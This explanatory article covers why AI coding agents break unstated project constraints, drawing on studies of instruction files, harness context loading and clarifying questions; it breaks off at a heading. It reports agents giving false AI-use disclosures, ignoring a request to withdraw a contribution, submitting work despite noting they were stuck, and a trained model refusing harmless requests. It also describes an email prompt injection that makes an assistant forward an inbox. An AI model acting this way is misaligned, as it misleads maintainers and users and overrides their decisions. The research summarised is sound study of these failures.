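# Missing context and unstated project constraints as a cause of AI coding failures

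## What are project constraints, and how does a coding agent learn of them?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests its changes in a software repository on its own. The software that turns a model into an agent is called a harness. It assembles the model's input and carries out the actions the model requests. Two well-known harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. A developer describes a task in a sentence or two, and minutes or hours later the agent returns a change to the code, often with every test passing.

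A project constraint is a requirement on how a change is made or what it may touch, beyond the behaviour that the task asks for. Examples include using the project's logger instead of `print` and leaving the `generated/` directory alone. Coding agents often write code that works but breaks a constraint, and there are two broad explanations. The agent may never have received the constraint, either because nobody wrote it down or because the text never reached the model's context, which is all the text the model has before it when it decides what to do next. This is a specification gap, a difference between what the project requires and what anyone has told the agent, and better context should close it. Alternatively, the model may have had the constraint in its context and broken it anyway, in which case adding more text may do little.

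### A statement that passes every test

Take a small accounting package with a class for accounts:

```python
# accounts/account.py
class Account:
    def __init__(self):
        self._entries = []            # (date, amount)

    def deposit(self, date, amount):
        self._entries.append((date, amount))

    def balance(self):
        return sum(amount for _, amount in self._entries)
```

The methods `deposit()` and `balance()` are this module's public interface, meaning the functions, classes and data that other code is meant to use. Everything else is internal, including the list `_entries`. The leading underscore marks a name as internal only by convention, and Python lets any code read it.

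A developer asks an agent for a monthly statement. Neither public method returns individual deposits, so the agent goes to the list:

```python
# reports/statement.py
def monthly_statement(account, year, month):
    return [(d, a) for d, a in account._entries
            if (d.year, d.month) == (year, month)]
```

The feature passes its test, which opens an account, makes two deposits in March and one in April, requests the March statement and checks that it contains the right two lines.

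No test of this kind could have caught the shortcut, because it only compares outputs for given inputs. Suppose a more careful developer had added a public method to `Account`, say `entries_in(year, month)`, and built the statement on that. Both versions would return the same list for every account and every month, so any test that accepts one would accept the other. The constraint is about how the code gets the list, which can't be determined from the list itself. A tool that inspects the source text could find the stray underscore, but the tests for a requested feature normally just run the code.

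Reading `_entries` directly can cause problems later. Suppose that after a year the maintainers decide to save memory by combining the entries of each closed year into a single opening figure. They edit `account.py`, `balance()` returns the same sums as before, and the tests of `Account` pass. The statement's own test also passes, because its test account has no entries from a closed year. But a customer who asks for a statement from last March now gets an empty page. If the statement had used a public method, the maintainers would have seen in `account.py` that other code depends on the old entries. Instead, they have to search the whole repository for code that uses `_entries` before they can safely change it, and a public interface is meant to make that search unnecessary.

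So one change can need two separate scores. Task success is whether the change passes the tests for the requested behaviour, and the compliance rate is the share of applicable constraints that the change kept. The monthly statement passes on task success, but its compliance rate is zero if this was the only constraint that applied. A benchmark that reports only task success would count it as a full success.

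### Two rules about public interfaces

"Respect the public interface" can mean two different things, and people often run them together.

One project constraint is that the agent must leave the public interface of the module it is editing unchanged, to protect the module's callers. An agent that renames `balance()` to `current_balance()`, or swaps the arguments of `deposit()`, breaks code elsewhere, possibly in other companies' programs that no local test covers. Anthropic's *Give Claude context*, a help page for Claude Code users, suggests this correction for an agent that breaks the rule: "That changes the public API; keep the signature the same."

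The other rule is that the agent's code should use only the public parts of any module it calls. This leaves the module's maintainers free to rearrange its internals. The code for the monthly statement breaks this rule, even though it leaves the public interface of `Account` unchanged. An agent could also change that interface while following this rule, by renaming `balance()` and calling it by its new name everywhere.

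In the accounting package, the two rules are in tension. The public interface has only `deposit()` and `balance()`, so nobody can write the statement without either reading an internal or adding to that interface. Most maintainers would accept a new method, since it leaves existing callers alone, and would take "unchanged" to mean "nothing removed or altered". An agent that takes "do not change the public interface" literally might read `_entries` instead. Stating only one of the rules can therefore make the outcome worse.

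### Four places where a constraint can get lost

Suppose the maintainers have a rule that code outside `accounts/` must use only the public methods of `Account`. The agent's statement breaks that rule, which could have happened in four ways.

1. Nobody wrote the rule down. The maintainers know it from an old bug and enforce it in code review. A model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, a limit that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives as one reason for spelling policies out. The agent had the request, the code and an underscore.
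2. Somebody wrote it where the agent did not look: on the team's wiki, in a contributors' guide that nothing pointed to, or in a guidance file that the harness did not load.
3. The harness loaded the rule and the model did not follow it. The sentence was in the context from the first step, and the agent wrote `account._entries` all the same.
4. Another source contradicted it. The rule was in the context, but so was `reports/yearly.py`, an older report that the agent opened as a pattern and that reads `_entries` itself. Or a second guidance file still contained the line "build reports from `Account._entries`", left over from the first version of the package.

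The offending line of code is identical in all four cases, so a reviewer can't tell them apart without knowing what text the model had. Even then, it can be hard to tell whether the model dropped a rule or followed a bad example instead, because any sizeable repository contains some code that breaks its own rules.

### How text reaches the model

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's harness builds the model's input. Each item carries a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it; in decreasing order the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. When a session starts in the accounting repository, the model receives roughly this, in order:

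1. A system message controlled by OpenAI's server, the definitions of the tools that the agent may use, and a set of base instructions that come with the model.
2. A developer message on permissions: which folders the agent may write to, and when it has to ask before running a command. A second developer message follows if the user has configured one.
3. A user message holding the project's guidance. This is where instruction files come in, files such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` that the harness loads for the agent.
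4. A short user message with the working directory and the shell.
5. The request itself: add a monthly statement.

At this point the model's input contains none of the code in `account.py`. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the input, and calls the model again with the whole text. This repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another tool call. The agent learns about the code only through the output of its own tool calls.

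Claude Code similarly delivers `CLAUDE.md` as a user message directly after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's documentation. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces the preamble that Claude Code puts before the file, which includes the claim that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI wraps its instruction text in a tag and adds no such emphasis.

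A written constraint can fail to reach the model in several ways because of how the harness loads instruction files. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes the loading rules for Codex. The harness reads one file from the user's home configuration, then at most one from each directory on the path from the repository root to the directory where the session started. If the rule about `Account` is in `accounts/AGENTS.md` and the developer launched Codex from the root, the harness does not load that file, though the agent may still find it on its own. The harness also does not load a file named `TEAM_GUIDE.md` unless the user has added that name to a list, and it stops adding text once the combined size reaches a limit, which is 32 KiB by default.

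Claude Code, by contrast, loads the `CLAUDE.md` files at and above the working directory at launch, and loads one in a subdirectory when the agent reads a file there. In the accounting example, it would load `accounts/CLAUDE.md` at a good time, when the agent opens `account.py`. Until 18 September 2026, Claude Code did not load `AGENTS.md` unless a `CLAUDE.md` imported or linked to it, so when a project kept its rules only in `AGENTS.md`, some contributors' agents received them and others did not. Other harnesses supported `AGENTS.md` earlier. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025) announced support for it in August 2025, along with support for `CLAUDE.md` and Google's `GEMINI.md`.

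An agent can also lose a rule partway through a task. Models can take in only so much text, so on long tasks both harnesses replace the accumulated conversation with a shorter version. Claude Code then rereads the project's root `CLAUDE.md` from disk, but it doesn't reread one in a subdirectory until the agent next opens a file there. A constraint that the developer only typed into the conversation may be lost permanently. An agent keeps almost nothing between sessions. Claude Code saves notes from past corrections, but only on one machine, so if a developer tells the agent to stay out of `_entries`, a colleague's agent won't have that instruction.

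### The instruction hierarchy

The roles matter because developers train models to treat some text as more authoritative than other text. The reason was security. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives the example of an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message. The message contains an order to forward the entire inbox to a stranger, and the assistant obeys. This is a prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in text that the model was only supposed to process. The paper compares models at the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes a ranking in which system messages come first, then user messages, then the model's own output, and then tool output.

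Models would have been useless if they refused to act on any lower-ranked text, so the training distinguished instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones from instructions that don't. For the first kind, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second kind, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the planted instructions. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, now many generations old. Its defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks, which were left out of the training, rose by over 30%, but it also ignored or refused some harmless requests. In later OpenAI work, *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini, a model since followed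 by OpenAI's GPT-6 models, on a new set of such conflicts and raised its average score across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also note that a failure to rank two instructions properly is easy to confuse with a plain failure to follow instructions, which is relevant to coding.

The 2024 scheme would cause trouble if it were applied to a coding agent without exceptions, because Wallace and colleagues assumed that *any* instruction found during browsing or tool use was illegitimate, and a repository contains many legitimate ones. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, allows for them. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives tool output no authority by default, but adds that a user who asks for a feature implicitly gives some authority to the project's own text, so the agent should act in line with AGENTS and README files and relevant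 code comments. OpenAI introduced a new edition on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition still has a chain of command, in updated form, and Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

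For the accounting package this means that the standing of the constraint depends on where somebody put it:

| Where it appears | How it reaches the model | Standing under the 2025 Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| A line in the root `AGENTS.md` | Message in the user role, before the request | Instruction at user level |
| A comment above `_entries`: "internal, do not use elsewhere" | Tool output, once the agent opens the file | None of its own; the user's request lends it some |
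| The underscore in `_entries` | Tool output | Information |
| An older report that reads `_entries` | Tool output, if the agent opens it | Information, pointing the wrong way |

The Model Spec covers only OpenAI's models, but Xu and Wu saw the same ordering in Claude Code, and they say it explains why agents tend to follow outdated instruction files. The ordering only settles conflicts between levels. Where no instruction covers a matter, agents do act on what they find in tool output. The ordering also can't settle a conflict between two instruction files, because they are at the same level. Codex places the file nearer the working directory later in the text so that it takes precedence, whereas Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude may pick one of two contradictory rules arbitrarily.

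### What instruction files contain and how fast they spread

The most thorough study of these files so far is Zarzycki's (2026) census, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*. It covers all 22,854 GitHub repositories that in mid-October 2026 had at least 1,000 stars, recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages, and it treats the `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` at the root of each as a single set of instructions. The median set is 818 words long. A tenth exceed 3,010 words, or about 20 kilobytes at six or seven characters a word, so Codex's default limit should cut off few root files on their own.

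Nearly all of the sets (98.2%) contain at least one rule. In an average repository, about half of the statements are rules, and the rest are descriptions of the project or references such as commands and links. Code conventions are the most common subject, with at least one rule in 74.4% of sets, ahead of building and delivery (72.6%) and the agent's workflow (67.3%). A rule about `_entries` would presumably fall under code conventions. If phrased as a ban, it would be in a minority, because although 77.8% of sets prohibit something, prohibitions average only 15.8% of a repository's directives. 74.0% of directives come without a reason, so an agent that reads "use only the public methods of `Account`" will typically not learn that the storage format is about to change.

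Zarzycki had Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 classify the statements and checked 60 by hand. The manual labels matched the models' labels 82–83% of the time on whether a statement was a rule or a description, but only 43–50% of the time on its subject area. It is therefore safe to say that nearly every file contains rules, but the 74.4% figure is better read as "most".

The number of agent instruction files has grown very fast. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, searched GitHub on 27 November 2026, leaving out forks and archived projects, and found 1.4 million `AGENTS.md` files. There were about 20,000 in August 2025, so the number grew roughly 70-fold in fifteen months. The starting figure is imprecise because it comes from archived copies of the format's website, which displayed "over 20k" unchanged from August to December 2025, but no plausible correction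 would make the growth slow. The total counts files rather than projects, and about half are in subfolders; 719,000 repositories have one at the root. There were another 1.1 million `CLAUDE.md` files. Sharma links the growth to the way people now use agents. A developer who approved every edit could object to `_entries` on the spot, but one who leaves an agent running for hours has to write the objection down beforehand.

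An agent can break a constraint even when it is written down. Anthropic's documentation describes `CLAUDE.md` as context, not enforced configuration. Sharma likewise says of instruction files in general that the model treats them as one input among many, and that nothing in the agent checks afterwards whether it followed the rules. How often agents follow the rules has to be measured, and so does whether the files improve the work at all. Studies disagree about whether they do improve it.

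Only 26.3% of the repositories in Zarzycki's census had a root `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, though the share reached 59.6% among the 89 with the most stars. Counting other formats raises the overall figure to 29.1%. In about seven out of ten popular, active projects, an agent therefore has no instruction file and must get the project's conventions from the request, the code and its training.

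## What does an agent do when a convention is not in its instructions?

When no rule covers a convention, an agent can copy a precedent, meaning an implementation choice visible in the existing code, or fall back on its default behaviour, which is what the model does when no rule or example points either way. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,625 trials to find out whether agents follow precedent or their defaults, and what it takes to make them do otherwise.

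They built a small Python web service, using the Flask framework, to track tasks and projects. It had six endpoints (addresses that each handle one kind of request). Three created, updated and listed tasks, and three did the same for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add an endpoint that fetches a single task.

The experiment covered six details that a programmer can settle in two equally correct ways. For example, the reply can give a task's identifier as the number `1` or as the text `"1"`. Hidden tests accepted either choice, and a separate program inspected the code to see which one the agent had made. The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol in Codex CLI. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Each agent did each version of the job 15 times, always on a fresh copy of the repository.

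### Default behaviour without any examples

To measure the defaults, the researchers deleted all six endpoint files and left only the database code and the skeleton of the service. All 360 runs passed the tests, and in 359 of them the agents made the same choices:

| Detail | What the agents did by default | The other correct version |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Number: `1` | Text: `"1"` |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
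| Yes/no fields | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Shape of the reply | The task's data directly | The same data inside an outer `data` field |
| Task not found | Return the error on the spot | Raise an error that a central handler turns into a reply |
| Priority labels | Look the label up in a dictionary | A chain of `if` and `elif` |

Zhu and colleagues point out that each default is the most direct way to write the code in Python and Flask. Most alternatives add a conversion, a wrapper or a longer name that the task doesn't require. An agent that has never seen a project's convention is therefore unlikely to follow it by chance, unless the convention is also the simplest way to write the code.

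### Precedent against default

The researchers then put the six files back and rewrote the detail in question in some or all of them. When all six files used the version the agents avoided by default, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs. For example, the agents used dictionary lookup in 59 of 60 runs by default, but in none when every file had an `if` chain.

Real code is often less uniform, so the researchers also mixed the two versions. For each detail, they chose one version in advance and varied which files used it. They chose the version that agents avoided by default for five of the six details. The exception was the priority labels, for which they chose the dictionary.

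| Files with the designated version | Runs in which the agent used it too |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 360 |
| One task file | 74 of 359 (21%) |
| Two task files | 175 of 360 (49%) |
| All three task files | 347 of 360 (96%) |
| All three project files, no task file | 13 of 360 (4%) |
| All six | 359 of 360 |

The new endpoint deals with tasks, so the existing task files are the code most closely related to it. Agents nearly always followed a convention that had three examples in those files, but three examples in the project files were almost never enough. The agents had not overlooked the project files. In the 45 runs where Sonnet had to choose an identifier format and some project files used text identifiers, it had those files in its context every time and explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 runs, but it still followed the task files. The project files did have some influence when they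 agreed with the task files. Sonnet wrapped its reply in a `data` field in 8 of 15 runs when only the task files did so, and in all 15 when the project files did too.

Results varied widely around the averages. Sonnet used text identifiers in 10 of 15 runs when only one task file had them, but no agent used the `is_` prefix more than once in 15 runs until all three task files had it. Which files held the examples also mattered. When two task files had text identifiers, gpt-6-sol copied them in none of 15 runs if those were the create and update files, and in all 15 if they were the update and list files. For field names, Sonnet followed a single example in the list file in 11 of 15 runs, but followed two examples in the other task files in none. Placement had no detectable effect on Opus in the one setting tested. The study does not explain why the list file has so much influence. Agents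 may take it as the model for the new endpoint because both only read tasks, but nobody has tested that.

Throughout this part of the study, the task description told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, though it did not name any. Zhu and colleagues included this instruction because contribution guidelines often contain a similar line. The 359 of 360 result therefore measures how well agents follow a general instruction to fit in, not what they would do unprompted. The instruction is less of a problem for the comparison between task files and project files, because the agents had it in both cases. That comparison shows which convention agents take the instruction to mean when a repository contains two. It doesn't show whether they choose by subject or by location, since the task files were closer to the new endpoint in both respects.

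### A written rule against all the existing code

In the last stage, the researchers tested two details, identifiers and the shape of the reply, with Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-6-sol. For each detail, they chose a target version and made all six files use the opposite one, so that only explicit guidance could lead an agent to the target. A run counted as a joint success if the code passed the hidden tests and used the target version.

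Without guidance, none of 60 runs succeeded. With a written rule in the task description, 59 of 60 succeeded, and with both a rule and a code example, all 60 did. With a code example alone, only 38 succeeded. All 22 failures came from Sonnet, which never switched to text identifiers when given only an example, while gpt-6-sol succeeded every time. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an example acts as one more precedent, competing with the six already in the repository.

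In a separate experiment, the rule worked in all 60 runs when it was in the task description and in all 60 when it was in an instruction file (`CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`).

But this was an unusually favourable kind of rule. One began "Serialize task identifiers as strings in the new endpoint", followed by a sentence giving it precedence over existing code. The study did not test the same rule without that second sentence, which a typical line in an instruction file lacks. The agents also had only one such rule to remember, on a short task. A rule that overrides every file in the repository will do so even when the rule is wrong, so an outdated instruction could do harm.

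Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of the study in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the existing handlers, the functions that answer requests, and had agents add a new one. For error handling, all 945 working solutions that they could classify followed the handlers for the same resource. For the shape of the reply, 355 of 417 (85%) did. No agent added a wrapper when the neighbouring handlers returned plain data, but only 148 of 210 solutions used one when the neighbours did. In the Go project, Sonnet never did. Adding a rule to the instruction file again had a large effect. When every neighbouring handler returned plain data, the rule raised joint success on a wrapped reply from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120.

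### What this implies for the accounting package

Suppose a developer asks for the monthly statement, and `reports/` already contains `yearly.py`, which reads `account._entries`. Nobody has written down that reports should use only public methods.

If `yearly.py` is the only existing report, every local precedent favours reading the internal list, `_entries`. The agent's default probably does too, because `Account` has no public method that returns individual deposits. Following the convention means adding one to `account.py`, while reading the list takes a single expression. In the Flask service, when all six files agreed with the default, the agents followed it in all 360 runs. An agent in this position will very likely read `_entries`, and a reviewer who blames it for ignoring the architecture would be blaming it for breaking a rule that the existing code also breaks.

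Suppose that two other reports use a public method called `entries_in()`, and only `yearly.py` is left over from an earlier version. A single example among three task files swayed 21% of runs overall. For the priority labels, the only detail where the lone example matched the agents' default, it swayed 27 of 60 runs (45%). That figure comes from one detail in one small service, so it should not be applied directly to the reports. It does suggest that one old shortcut can be enough to sway an agent if it is also the easiest thing to write. The placement results add to the concern, because an agent writing a monthly report would probably open the yearly one first as a pattern.

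Good examples elsewhere might not help much. If the code in `invoices/` uses `entries_in()`, it plays the same role as the project files, which agents followed over the task files in at most 4% of runs.

The maintainers can rewrite `yearly.py` to replace its bad precedent with a good one, or they can write a rule that addresses the conflict explicitly: "Reports use only the public methods of `Account`; add a method if none fits. This takes precedence over existing reports that read `_entries`." Doing both would be safer than doing only one.

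The comparison is imperfect because none of the six details in the study involved a module boundary. Both versions of each detail were acceptable code, whereas the underscore in `_entries` is a widely known warning that models have seen many times in training. The underscore may hold some agents back, but how much is unknown.

### Rules that the harness does not load

Many projects keep written rules in files that harnesses don't load, such as `CONTRIBUTING.md` or the template for pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers review and then merge or close). Human newcomers are expected to read these files before contributing. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents read them too.

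The RepoComplianceBench benchmark consists of 106 real issues from 49 repositories that have rules about AI-generated contributions. The rules ban such contributions, require contributors to disclose the use of AI, require certain checks before submission, or reserve a step for a human. The agents had to fix each issue, commit the change and write a pull request description. The four agents were GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, an open-source harness. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their models with newer ones.

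Agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of the 347 runs (3.5%) where the harness had not already loaded the rule. Yang and colleagues counted 248 violations in unaided runs, and in 242 of them the agent never opened the file. Agents regularly read neighbouring code because they need it to do the task, but they can fix a bug without knowing the contribution policy, so the task gives them no reason to open the policy file.

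The researchers then tried adding the exact rule to the project's `AGENTS.md`. In a separate condition they let the agent finish, and if it had broken the rule, they sent it one message naming the rule and asking for a correction. The ranges below run from the least to the most compliant agent:

| Rule | Unaided | Rule quoted in `AGENTS.md` | After one corrective message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
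| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Do not contribute | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a human | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

Missing context was clearly a large part of the disclosure problem. Quoting the rule roughly doubled compliance for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet and more than tripled it for GPT-5.3-Codex, though DeepSeek did not improve. Even then, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes made false disclosures, signing their work as Claude.

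GPT-5.5 ran the checks in 92% of unaided runs, almost certainly by default, since the agents so rarely opened the policies. GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 4%. Quoting the rule changed neither figure much, but a direct corrective message after the fact got GPT-5.3-Codex to run them every time. The paper concludes that reminders and quotations restored compliance to 77–100%, but its figures support that only for the corrective message, and not for every agent.

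A ban on AI contributions is a special case, because an agent can comply only by abandoning the task its user set. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs in which the message told it to withdraw. Missing context can't explain that result, but the result is also weak evidence of how agents treat a rule like "use only public methods", which leaves the task intact. The results for steps reserved for humans come from only nine or ten runs per agent.

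Unlike all of these, a code style rule is something an agent may pick up without reading any policy. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) collected 823 ordinary contribution rules from 12 Python projects, covering everything from test names to commit messages, and wrote a small program to check each one. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 on 500 tasks, each in two open-source harnesses. The task description included the web addresses of the project's policy documents and an instruction to consult them before starting.

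The agents tried to fetch a policy document in only 28.9% of runs and got any policy text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed for mundane reasons, such as a harness cutting off long output. Attempt rates varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Luna made an attempt in 75.6% of its runs in the OpenHands harness, and Kimi K2.5 in 3.6%. When all the rules were in one local file and the agents were told to read it, they opened it in 91.6% of runs.

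That raised the average compliance rate from about 57% to 66%, while task success barely changed. The gain depended heavily on the kind of rule. These are the figures for OpenHands:

| Kind of rule | Agent had to find the rules | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84% | 86% |
| Tests and test style | 71% | 75% |
| Git and commit conventions | 63% | 90% |
| Pull request and release details | 40% | 59% |
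| AI-assisted contributions | 21% | 31% |

Dang and colleagues attribute the high figure for style to training, since models write idiomatic code by default. The surrounding code probably helps too, as Zhu and colleagues observed. Neither training nor surrounding code helps much with commit messages, where projects can have opposite conventions, as when Django requires an issue number and Flask forbids one. So an unread rule matters most when an agent couldn't infer it from good practice or the neighbouring files. The percentages are rough, because about two thirds of the checking programs only approximate their rule, and human reviewers rejected roughly one in eight of the programs they sampled.

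### Evidence from real pull requests

It is harder to establish how often conventions cause trouble in practice. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without it. The tool was new then and ran on models that are now several generations old. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others.

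Of the merged agent pull requests, 45.1% received further changes before the merge. Of those, 23.4% (about one in ten of all merged agent pull requests) needed style corrections, such as naming or import order, and 27.1% needed restructuring, in some cases to fit the project's architecture. Merged human pull requests needed further changes almost as often (41.5%), but the researchers did not sort those changes by type, so it isn't clear whether agents break style conventions more often than people do.

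One of the rejected pull requests resembles the accounting example. The agent had bypassed the project's own mechanism for serialization, which converts objects into a form that a program can store. Such cases seem to be rare among rejections. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) took a sample from 33,596 pull requests by five agents and sorted 562 rejected ones by hand. In 228 cases no human had meaningfully engaged with the pull request, 142 were duplicates, and 99 failed the project's automated builds or tests. Their scheme has no category for broken code conventions, although some of the 99 may have failed an automatic style check.

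Conventions come up more often when maintainers repair a pull request than when they reject one, probably because a maintainer who likes a change can fix a name more quickly than they can discuss it. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* that reviewers had visibly stepped in on 56 of 364 merged agent pull requests (15.4%), commonly over missing tests, the configuration of automated checks or repository conventions, and less often over the core function.

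Review comments show in more detail what knowledge is missing. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites one from a project where an agent had documented a function. The reviewer pointed out that "the more common pattern is to use `async_evaluate_dataframe` for batch evaluations", a function that already existed in a file outside the change. Of 92,042 comments on agent pull requests, 6.5% named existing code outside the change. This is likely an underestimate, because the automatic method misses many references. The rate rose with repository size for both agent and human pull requests, with no robust difference between the two, so people also miss things that the project already contains. Such comments are one source from which tools can automatically collect unwritten conventions.

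None of this evidence can show why an agent broke a convention. Maintainers often give no reason even for rejecting a pull request. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, found no explanation for 67.9% of the 654 rejected pull requests they read. Poor design accounted for 0.9% of rejections for agents and 5.5% for humans, but those are about five and six pull requests respectively, too few to conclude that agents design better.

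Even a clear explanation covers only what was wrong with the code. The correction looks the same however the rule got lost, and the pull request doesn't record what text the model had or what the developer changed before submitting. Session logs are better because they preserve what the developer asked for. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 20,574 of these logs for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, so they could separate requests that left something out from explicit constraints that the agent broke.

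## Does an agent notice that information is missing, and does asking help?

An agent that can't find a rule in its instructions or in the code can ask the developer. Before writing the monthly statement, it could ask, "`Account` has no public method that returns deposits. May I read `_entries`, or should I add a method?" The developer could answer in a sentence. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides this skill into three abilities: detecting that the request is incomplete, asking for the information that matters, and using the answer. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another, and most studies measure some of them more thoroughly than others.

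### Telling an incomplete request from a complete one

Vijayvargiya and colleagues started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python repositories. Human annotators had already checked that each issue contained enough detail to solve it. The researchers had GPT-4o write a short version of every issue that kept the general problem but left out details an agent would need to solve it, such as code snippets and error messages. A second GPT-4o played the user. It had the full issue and answered only from that text, or replied that it didn't have the information.

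To test detection, the researchers randomly gave each agent either the full or the short version of an issue and told it, with varying insistence, that it could ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, telling the two versions apart 89% of the time under the most insistent prompt. Under the mildest prompt, it asked about only 56% of the short issues. When pressed hard to ask, Llama 3.1 70B asked about 94% of the short issues and 93% of the full ones, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. These models are now several generations old and the percentages are out of date, but the test still shows that asking about every issue is no better evidence of detection than never asking.

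The paper's most prominent result is that interaction raised the share of issues solved by up to 74%, in relative terms, compared with agents given the same shortened issues and no chance to ask questions. The prompt told the interactive agents that details were missing and required them to ask, because otherwise they mostly asked nothing. The figure therefore measures how much asking helps when an agent is told to ask. Even with the answers, Sonnet 4 reached only 89% of its score on the full issues, and Llama 54%.

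Many gaps come to light only after work has begun. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them software issues and half database queries. In one task, the specification left out a fallback value that a parser needed. The researchers tested GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all of which now have successors. With all the information supplied, these models solved 67–85% of the software tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing information, they solved 1–9%.

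That collapse somewhat exaggerates the weakness, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. On the software tasks, the agents' questions uncovered 24–36% of the gaps. An agent that finds each gap a third of the time, independently of the others, will find all four gaps in a task in 1 attempt out of 81. Still, missing two thirds of the gaps is a poor result, and the agents did not always ask about the gaps they noticed. In 45% of one class of failures, Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

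### Which questions are worth asking

A developer will answer only a limited number of questions, so it matters which ones the agent asks. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which kinds of missing information hurt an agent's performance most. They sorted the contents of issues into six categories, such as error information, expected behaviour and implementation details, and used GPT-5 to rewrite the SWE-bench Verified issues with one to three categories removed. An agent built on the open-weight model Seed OSS 36B solved 23.7% of 700 of these rewrites, compared with 43.8% when the issues were complete.

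They used Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to divide that loss among the categories. A category's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every order in which the categories could be added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent solves 20% of issues with neither the error message nor the implementation details, 40% with only the error message, 28% with only the details, and 44% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first (from 20% to 40%) and 16 if it comes second (from 28% to 44%), so its Shapley value is 18. The implementation details add 8 points if they come first and 4 if they come second, so their value is 6. The two values sum to 24 points, the full gain from having both. Removing one category at a time from the full issue would have given them 16 and 4, leaving 4 points unexplained.

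Six categories give many more combinations, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to the 700 results and computed the values from its predictions. Error information had the largest average effect (0.183) and implementation details the second largest (0.098). Expected behaviour (0.057) and references to outside material (0.036) mattered less. The confidence intervals overlap, so this order is tentative. The researchers also argue that the information people omit most often is not the information that matters most. That claim is shaky because the paper's table and text are inconsistent about whether error information or expected behaviour is the category missing from 65% of underspecified issues.

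The researchers used these values to train CLARITI, a small model with 8 billion parameters whose only job is to write questions for the agent. The training rewarded questions that the issue didn't already answer, that were specific to the issue, that a user could plausibly answer, and that aimed at the high-value categories. On 250 shortened issues, the results were:

| Who asked the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
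|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the issue was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI resolved only three more issues than GPT-5, so their task success was about the same. Its main advantage was that it needed 41% fewer questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, CLARITI's success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than without asking any questions. The researchers think questions the user can't answer clutter the agent's context.

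The implementation details category is closest to project constraints because it includes restrictions on how to make the change. CLARITI asked about these details in 12.3% of its questions, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5, and asked more about error messages instead. This shift makes sense for a model rewarded for task success, but it also suggests that such training could make an agent less likely to ask about `_entries`.

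### Clarifying a whole project before building it

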